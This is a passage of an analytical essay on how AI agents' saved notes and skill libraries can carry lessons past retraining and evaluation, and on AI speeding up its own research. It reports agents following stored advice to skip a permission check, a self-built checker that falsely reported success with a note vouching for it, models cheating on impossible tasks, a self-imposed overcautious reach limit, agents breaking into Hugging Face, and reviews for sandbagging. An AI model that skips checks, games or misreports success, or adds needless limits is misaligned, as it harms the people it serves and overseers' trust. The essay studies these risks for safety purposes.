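Ways of working can also carry over to a different model. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a memory package called Recuris from the failures of one mid-sized model, Doubao-2.0-Pro, and gave it unchanged to nine other models. On 114 customer-service tasks in a simulated online shop, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 72.4% of attempts without the package and 87.9% with it, while GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 58.3% to 76.1%. Doubao gained 23.3 percentage points, but Gemini 3.7 Flash gained only 4.8, and two of the Qwen models gained 0.3. On a set of airline tasks, Gemini did 1.5 points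 worse with the package, though that could be chance.

Little of this gain came from the skills, which are written advice. The package also contains a checklist of what the customer still needs, and it ticks off a step only when the shop's system confirms it. Doubao's success rate rose from 58.1% to 82.0% with the checklist alone, but only to 60.1% with the skills alone. The other models probably benefited mostly from a habit of finishing the job. The results include 28 tasks that Yu and colleagues had used to build and screen the package. On the remaining 86, the packages that worked added between 9 and 17 percentage points for Doubao.

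In He and Yang's *SkillCommit* (2026), written skills alone transferred well from one model to another. Qwen3.6-35B wrote skills that raised the smaller Qwen3.5-9B's average score from 36.9% to 69.6% on six tests of rules, law and logic. The larger model scored 47.3% without skills. The system had the correct answers while it was learning, but a business often wouldn't have them.

Agents controlling robots could do worse with their own library of saved code and notes than with none. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li et al., 2026), agents wrote control programs for robot arms and carried such a library from one task to the next. On the 105 hardest simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9% without a library and 42.4% with its own. It scored 55.7% with Kimi K3's library and 60.6% with Opus 5's. GPT-5.6 Sol had saved mostly recipes for locating objects and few ways of checking its grip. When an old setting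 failed in a new scene, it kept adjusting the setting instead of dropping it.

Mistakes can persist in the same way. One agent running on Opus 5 wrote a program to judge whether it had put an object in the right place. It tuned the program on 16 attempts, of which only three had failed, and in those three nothing had moved. The program later reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong. The agent had saved a note stating as fact that the program could be trusted, and every later session relied on it. That run scored 4.6%, while two runs with the same set-up but without the program scored 15.5% and 23.6%. The model did not change during the run, but a successor model would have found the same note.

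### If the shop deletes the folder

Suppose the web shop moves from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. Its folder holds both the useful note about the clocks and the advice to skip the permission check.

Deleting the folder whenever the model is replaced removes everything in it, good and bad, so no store can grow for longer than one model's time in service. But the next agent to meet the failing evening test has to spend an hour on it again.

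The bad advice may soon come back, though, because the permission check is still slow and the new agents do the same jobs. Yu and colleagues had two separately built programs study the same 16 failures and write remedies. The programs shared no code but produced much the same remedies, including a record of what the customer had authorised and a check before acting. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, some models picked up a bad habit in a single session.

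Traces of the note can also remain elsewhere. The shop still runs the software that agents wrote while following it, and if the developer trained the successor on the old agents' output, its weights may contain some of the lesson.

The shop could keep its original logs, delete the notes and have Fable 5.2 write new ones. The retrained model would then decide what was worth saving, so its alignment training would have some influence on the new notes. Goyal and Ray recommend keeping a protected copy of the history for such repairs, where privacy rules allow. Their experiment measured only how many facts the rebuilt notes kept, so we don't know whether rebuilt notes would be safer.

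### If the folder stays and training ignores it

A customer who switches models and keeps its files is in this position, unless the developer happened to train on those files. The retraining corrects the model's general habits, including how it reacts to notes it has never seen. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, for example, saved notes led Fable 5 to skip necessary checks far less often than Sonnet 4.6.

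Retraining a model does not correct the notes its agents have stored, and nobody has tested the retrained model with those notes. Testing the model alone can be misleading, as the Recuris results show. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash started only 1.1 points apart in the simulated shop, but the package raised one model's score by 15.6 points and the other's by 4.8, a difference that an evaluator could not have predicted from the starting scores alone.

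Retraining more often doesn't help with notes outside coverage. Suppose a store adds five points to a system's score every ten weeks, and these gains carry over fully to each new model. If the shop upgrades every ten weeks and deletes the store each time, the store never contributes more than five points. If the shop keeps the store and the developer trains and tests without it, the untested part of the score reaches 25 points after 50 weeks, whether the developer has retrained the model five times or fifty. Real gains would often shrink when the store moves to a new model, as GPT-5.6 Sol's library suggests, but retraining more often would not cause this.

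### If training includes the folder

A developer can also train the model while it uses a store. SkillRL does this by developing a model and its skill library together, and *TalentRL* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the method. The model attempts a task with the most relevant skills in its context window, and a program grades the result. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. A language model also revises the library based on the successes and failures, so the next attempts use both new weights and new skills.

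TalentRL adds a step in which the model first chooses a general strategy. Asked where the author of the novel behind *Blade Runner* was born, it might choose to identify the novel and its author before looking up the birthplace. The system then favours skills that belong to this strategy. To find out whether the choice helped, it repeats the task without any skills, with fewer skills, and without the strategy. The skills' contribution to one attempt is

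grade with the skills − grade without them

Training makes the model more likely to choose that strategy again if it succeeds only with the skills, but this comparison has no effect if the model succeeds with or without them.

Qwen2.5-7B averaged 27.2% on seven question-answering tests before this training. Training on worked examples raised its average to 31.6% with SkillRL's approach and 34.7% with TalentRL's. Reinforcement learning then added 7.6 to 9.3 points for the three models that Chen and colleagues trained. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning can improve how agents use saved experience.

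This kind of training can correct both the store and how the model uses it, and testing with the store loaded evaluates the system that customers will run. But the training corrects only what the grade measures, which in TalentRL is success at the task. An agent that skips the permission check completes its work just as well, so the training would reward it for following the bad advice. The model could then learn the habit in its weights, and deleting the note from the folder would no longer remove it.

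A developer could also grade safety by comparing how the agent behaves with and without its store. If the agent checks permissions without the store but skips that check with it, something in the store is responsible. This test covers only the stores the developer has copied, as they were on the day of the copy. A company with 100,000 customers could test a small sample of their stores at best.

### What developers can do that selection couldn't

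A developer can read an agent's stored text file and delete an idea from it in seconds, without waiting for the next model, whereas natural selection had no way to edit culture directly. This is the strongest reason to doubt that the gap for AI will resemble the one between culture and genes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* counts readable memories as a benefit, because a monitoring program can see what an agent knows as well as what it is doing. A filter can also check the little that an agent kept instead of everything it saw.

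Developers can test entries before agents rely on them. In He and Yang's system, a new skill has to fix the task that prompted it. A broader skill that replaces several narrow ones must solve every task they solved, and the system keeps earlier versions for inspection. Yu and colleagues accept a change only if it repairs a failure without making other tasks worse. The accepted changes disturbed four of the 42 tasks that the agent had solved reliably. A larger share went wrong when the agent repeated its tasks with an unchanged package. A developer could expand such a check to include tasks in which the agent should ask for permission.

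Better records would make deletion more precise. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* proposes storing the content of each piece of knowledge along with its form, the conditions under which it holds, its source, and how well it has been confirmed. If a company learned that one model had given bad advice for a month, it could then find and remove everything that model wrote in that time. A later model could also distinguish a fact about the shop from a tip meant only for its predecessor.

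Correcting the store may not be necessary. If alignment training gives a model stable values, these may govern how it uses anything it reads, including notes written after training. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved like this in Vaid's experiments, where it reported the faulty test instead of copying a teammate's cheat. Opus 4.8 is a counterexample, since its own notes from routine repairs made it cheat much more often on impossible tasks. Alignment training evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will use a store well, but the better models show that it can help a great deal.

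### Stores that nobody can review

An agent's memory store is easy to read only while it is small. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post by HunterJay, describes a hypothetical agent that does ten tasks a day and saves about 1,000 tokens of notes after each. In 50 days it would have 500,000 tokens, or roughly 375,000 words, which a person could read in about 25 hours. That is manageable for one shop, but for 100,000 customers the reading would take 2.5 million hours, a year's work for about 1,250 people. Some stores are far larger. Gao, Huang and colleagues mention a network of facts with more than 900 million entries, drawn from 50 million documents, which would take over 28 years to read at one entry a second without a break.

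AI reviewers could read all of this, but they would also have to recognise what is harmful. Liang and colleagues found that notes that looked fairly narrow were almost as dangerous as broad ones. The note that described the faulty robot program as reliable looked like an ordinary fact, and a reviewer would have had to check it against recordings of the robot. Lessons can also be too cautious. On a real robot, Fable 5.1 decided that the arm could reach no further than 0.49 metres, although it could reach 0.56 metres with the gripper tilted. Fable failed on the two test scenes beyond that limit. Wang and colleagues traced 29 of 34 failed or partly failed tests of Fable's programs to a limit, rule or movement that the agent had chosen itself.

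Deleting a harmful entry may not remove the harm either, because another entry might contain the same advice. Over eight accepted changes, Recuris added 51 skills, revised two and removed none, and 17 pairs were nearly identical. When Yu and colleagues removed several skills from one package, its results barely changed. This redundancy makes a useful library robust, but it would also keep bad advice in place.

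Many stores are also outside the developer's control. Separate organisations run their own agents, with their own tools and rules about who may see what, and the developer may have no right to open their files. Text is easy to copy, so a shop that deletes a note might leave copies of it in ten other folders. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that if everything an agent has learned is in files, the agent can spread it without anyone stealing the model's weights.

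All of this assumes that people can read the store. An agent can also save what it learns as lists of numbers that the model takes in directly. Nobody can search such a store for advice about permission checks, though a developer could still delete all of it or test the agent with and without it. According to the same post, opaque memories are especially worrying when many agents share them. Developers therefore have an advantage over natural selection as long as stores stay in text and developers can access them, but both conditions would be harder to maintain if stores worked better in some other form.

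### A little character training every day

If trained values can govern how a model uses its notes, developers could keep strengthening those values through character training. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) defines this as post-training that shapes a model's traits, values and manner. For agents whose weights change in use, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a small amount of character training each day before the model goes back to work.

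The post compares this to Cursor's five-hour cycle, which Jackson and colleagues described in March 2026. They don't mention character training, so the daily version is a proposal to use a fast cycle like Cursor's for a different purpose.

Its main attraction is that when an agent handled a new situation badly, the developer could train it to do better the next day. The post suggests this might work more reliably than rewriting the system prompt, which is the usual fix today. It also says methods that make new skills last may not do the same for alignment. There is little evidence either way, since researchers had published hardly anything on character training by mid-2026, according to RLHF Book.

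Daily training doesn't by itself change what agents have stored in a folder. Sixty-nine days passed between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and the shop's note about the permission check would survive 69 daily training sessions as easily as one. The note would become harmless only if training made the model unwilling to follow such advice from any source. A developer could test this by loading the same folder after each session and counting how often the agents still skip the check. If the number didn't fall, someone would have to find the note.

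## What happens to the gap as AI does more of the research

AI agents now do part of the work of building their successors, such as writing training code and monitoring training runs. This could shorten the correction cycle of retraining and evaluation. But the same agents can also run more experiments and save more of what they learn, so whether the gap widens depends on whether knowledge accumulation speeds up more than the correction cycle does.

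### What limits each speed

Agents need computing power to accumulate knowledge, and OpenAI's researchers are using much more of it. Until June 2026, their agents worked fewer total hours than the researchers did, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices. By November, the median was $2,400 a day.

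Research speed grows more slowly than the number of agents. In the best case of Nunn and colleagues' model, a group has to be 100 times as large to advance ten times as fast. Agents also need experiments and reliable checks of the results. An experiment that needs 1,000 chips for a day still needs them however quickly an agent designed it. These needs slow the web shop's agents less, because they learn from jobs they would do anyway and can test the shop's software in seconds.

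Correction needs training runs, computing power for evaluation, and people to judge the results. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects those tasks to become the main bottleneck.

Suppose a developer needs 30 days to get from a snapshot to a release: ten for training, ten for automated tests and ten for people to discuss the results. If AI makes the training and the tests ten times as fast, the total falls to 12 days. Even if both took no time, the discussion would still take ten days, so this part of the cycle can't become more than three times as fast unless people decide more quickly or let AI decide for them.

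In a discussion of a post by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, participants apply the same arithmetic to programming. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and every piece of code requires a fixed amount of that work, even instant coding could only double their output. But Anthropic has reported an eightfold rise in the lines of code its staff add. Either the other work limits output less than this arithmetic assumes, or much of the extra code contributes little. One participant suggests that when code is easier to produce, a team can test more ideas but finds good ones only about as often as before.

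Model training and running agents also compete for the same chips. On 7 August, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and moved work on it to more secure systems. Over the next week, reinforcement learning on models of that class used 59.2% less computing power. Work on other models used 17.2% more, offsetting about 85% of the drop. A developer that slows the training of one model may therefore free chips for agents running on another.

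### Tenfold and threefold

In the earlier model, new knowledge can go up to 90 days without a correction. If accumulated capability doubles every 180 days, it grows at most 1.4-fold in that time.

Suppose AI research makes accumulation ten times as fast and correction only three times as fast. Capability then doubles every 18 days and the longest wait is 30 days, so the largest gain is

2^(30/18) ≈ 3.2-fold

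If both become ten times as fast, the longest wait is nine days and the largest gain is

2^(9/18) ≈ 1.4-fold

If accumulation speeds up by a factor a and correction by a factor c, the largest gain changes from G to G^(a/c). The new gain therefore depends heavily on how fast accumulation was at the start.

| | Capability first doubled every 180 days | Capability first doubled every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
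| Before any speed-up | 1.4-fold | 8-fold |
| Accumulation 10 times as fast, correction 3 times | 3.2-fold | 1,024-fold |
| Both 10 times as fast | 1.4-fold | 8-fold |

A thousandfold gain within a month is unlikely, because the agents would probably run out of useful things to learn first. But a developer whose agents already learn quickly has much more to lose if correction falls behind.

Equal speed-ups within a developer's own cycle also don't help anyone outside it. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report came 113 days after the date it applied to. In that time, capability grows about 1.5-fold if it doubles every 180 days, and about 78-fold if it doubles every 18 days. Outside reviewers, customers and governments would have to become ten times as fast too, to keep the gap from growing.

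Notes outside coverage would also pile up ten times as fast, since a shorter cycle doesn't reach them.

### Pope's two routes to fast progress

Pope rejects the comparison with evolution but still thinks AI progress could become very fast. AI could contribute to AI research, so that each improved model helps build the next. He expects progress to accelerate sharply around the time AI contributes more than people do. AI could also seek out its own training data. To become better at bioengineering, for example, it could run a series of biological experiments and learn from the results much faster than human scientists do.

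He expects neither route to match the human jump, because AI training doesn't waste learning the way animal life did before culture. He also expects the gains to be less general, because each new field requires new data. He thinks they will be easier to manage, because developers can study both routes with current systems.

Pope thinks alignment would mostly survive such progress. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and doesn't expect any of the advances to interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques. For instance, he expects training on human ratings to work about as well after developers change the balance between a model's size and the amount of training text.

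Mowshowitz replies that both routes closely resemble human culture. AI helping to train AI is like people working out how to teach each other, and gathering training data is like preparing lessons for children. He asks why research wouldn't speed up by orders of magnitude if AI could do a human researcher's job at machine speed and in many copies. He doesn't think it would change much if automation spread gradually from one role to the next. The information age has lasted decades, industrial civilisation centuries and farming millennia, so he would consider it a sharp enough turn if AI went from speeding up research to far surpassing people within years, with people mostly uninvolved in the final months.

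He is also unconvinced by Pope's list of techniques. The examples show that the techniques work with several ways of training models of similar strength, but they can't settle whether the techniques will fail on much stronger models, which is what he worries about.

The width of the gap depends not only on how long this period lasts but also on whether retraining and testing speed up as much as accumulation does. If they all sped up equally, the uncorrected gain would stay the same even if progress were compressed into months. If only accumulation sped up, the gap could widen even with slower progress. The effect of Pope's second route depends on how the new biological data is used. If a developer trains its next model on the data, evaluators can test that model before release, but if the agents keep the data in a store, they can use it the same day.

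### What OpenAI and METR have measured

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Some of both kinds of work is part of the correction cycle, so AI is already speeding up some of that cycle.

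Researchers chose to hand over these tasks, and the mix has changed as the agents improved. Longer tasks also still need people. In the six months before OpenAI's September post, researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

METR, which looked at results instead of tasks, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year.

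The blogger nostalgebraist suggests another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic may have sped up because it benefited from training models to reason at length, as OpenAI had earlier. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began this training, and agents were then too weak to have caused that. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. If AI assistance had added to the gain from reasoning, one might expect each company to have sped up twice, but each did so only once. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in the wider industry, where reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures.

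The sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain calculated for OpenAI's pretraining loss has a similar rival explanation. It begins at about the time of a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as the product of two years of research. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user called gw argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining during those years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact.

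Sevenfold faster progress in loss also doesn't mean sevenfold faster progress in what models can do. Two broad capability indices show no matching acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that could explain the mismatch, which is that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers.

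### Late 2027 or 2040

OpenAI says it already has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. When it published that target, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

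Some forecasts are even earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. By contrast, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

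Ege Erdil expects this to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take the prospect of automated AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They also see a large and growing difference between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

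The difference between checkable and open-ended work matters more for the gap than the date of full automation. Agents accumulate knowledge fastest on tasks where a program can check whether they succeeded. Deciding whether a model's aims are good, or whether a test missed something, is much more open-ended. If AI improves mainly at checkable work, accumulation could speed up long before anyone has automated all of a researcher's work, while the slowest parts of correction still depend on people.

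### How far AI can speed up testing

Much of an evaluation is running a model through many situations and reading what it did, and AI can help with both. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI review the model's reasoning. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). OpenAI has partly automated its measurements of automation by using an AI classifier to judge whether agents have completed researchers' tasks.

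In addition to using the AI review, METR asked OpenAI to complete a checklist, and the company's answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. A faster AI reviewer wouldn't shorten the wait for those answers.

METR's assessment of Anthropic a year later shows how much human work remains. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff about eleven weeks. The team used AI mainly to analyse data, and interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later removed from the published version had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Faster data analysis would have brought them to that uncertainty sooner but would not have resolved it.

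Stronger models can also make testing slower. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Once models pass nearly every task in a test, evaluators need harder tasks, and they must measure how long those tasks take people before they can interpret the scores. Evaluators gain little if AI halves the time needed to run a test but the test also stops being useful in half the time.

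Safety problems can interrupt training. After agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it tightened security and extended its monitoring. The Astra models still used some computing power for reinforcement learning during that time, but most of it went to testing the new safeguards. OpenAI had good reason to pause, but doing so delayed any correction that depended on that training.

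OpenAI hopes an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment, which would be the best reason to expect correction to catch up. But the company also writes that it cannot assume progress in alignment and safety will keep pace, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. There is evidence that AI helps with parts of testing, but none yet that it has made a whole round of testing and alignment work several times as fast.

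### Gains in weights and gains in stores

Most of the progress that METR measured came in new models, so it came from changes to the weights. The progress from GPT-4o to o3 did too, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. OpenAI could test o3 before releasing it.

A better training method doesn't make agents more capable until someone trains a model with it. If AI research mostly produces such methods, each new model will improve more on the last, and evaluators will have more to check but will still have a chance to do so. The risk is that they have too little time, or that the company's own agents use the model before the evaluators finish.

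Agents can use other discoveries without any model being retrained. OpenAI's staff report that agents are very good at fixing problems with the company's research systems. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with such problems saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. If an agent writes down how it repaired a stalled experiment, every agent with access to the note can use the method immediately. This kind of knowledge can speed up research for weeks before it affects any model's weights.

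A developer could separate the two kinds of gain by giving the same tasks to the old and new models, each with and without the store. Suppose the scores were as follows.

| | Without the store | With the store |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 50 |
| New model | 60 | 75 |

The new weights alone add 20 points, and the store adds 10 to the old model. Together they add 35, five more than the sum, because the new model makes better use of the notes. Testing the new model without the store would give a score of 60 instead of 75. OpenAI's rise from 23% to 46% can't be divided this way, because its models, its agents' tools and the tasks all changed between March and October.

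AI research could also blur the distinction by finding good ways for models to update their weights during use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes two designs by Google researchers. One, Titans, adds a memory network to a language model. When the model reads something surprising, the memory network stores it by slightly changing its own weights, so the model can retrieve it later.

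The same researchers' *Nested Learning* describes an ordinary language model as a system whose parts update at two extreme speeds. Its attention mechanism, which relates the words in the context window to each other, adapts to every new word but keeps nothing afterwards, while the other weights hold knowledge from training but never change in use. The researchers' design, Hope, adds parts that update at speeds in between, so new knowledge can pass gradually from the faster parts to the slower ones.

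In one experiment, a model learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few speakers. It lost most of its ability in Manchu when it learned Kalamang using only its context window, but with three levels of memory that updated at different speeds, it did nearly as well as if it had learned only one language. The experiments were small, though. The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters, and the largest model trained from scratch with Hope had 1.3 billion.

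Such learning would be expensive to offer to everyone, because a company can serve many users cheaply only while they share the same weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* therefore expects developers to start with separately computed updates shared among many users. Developers could test each update before releasing it, so these updates would work like a faster correction cycle. The post also suggests that businesses might pay for their own versions, trained continually on their code, documents and messages. Each version would accumulate knowledge like a private store, but nobody could look through it and delete individual entries.
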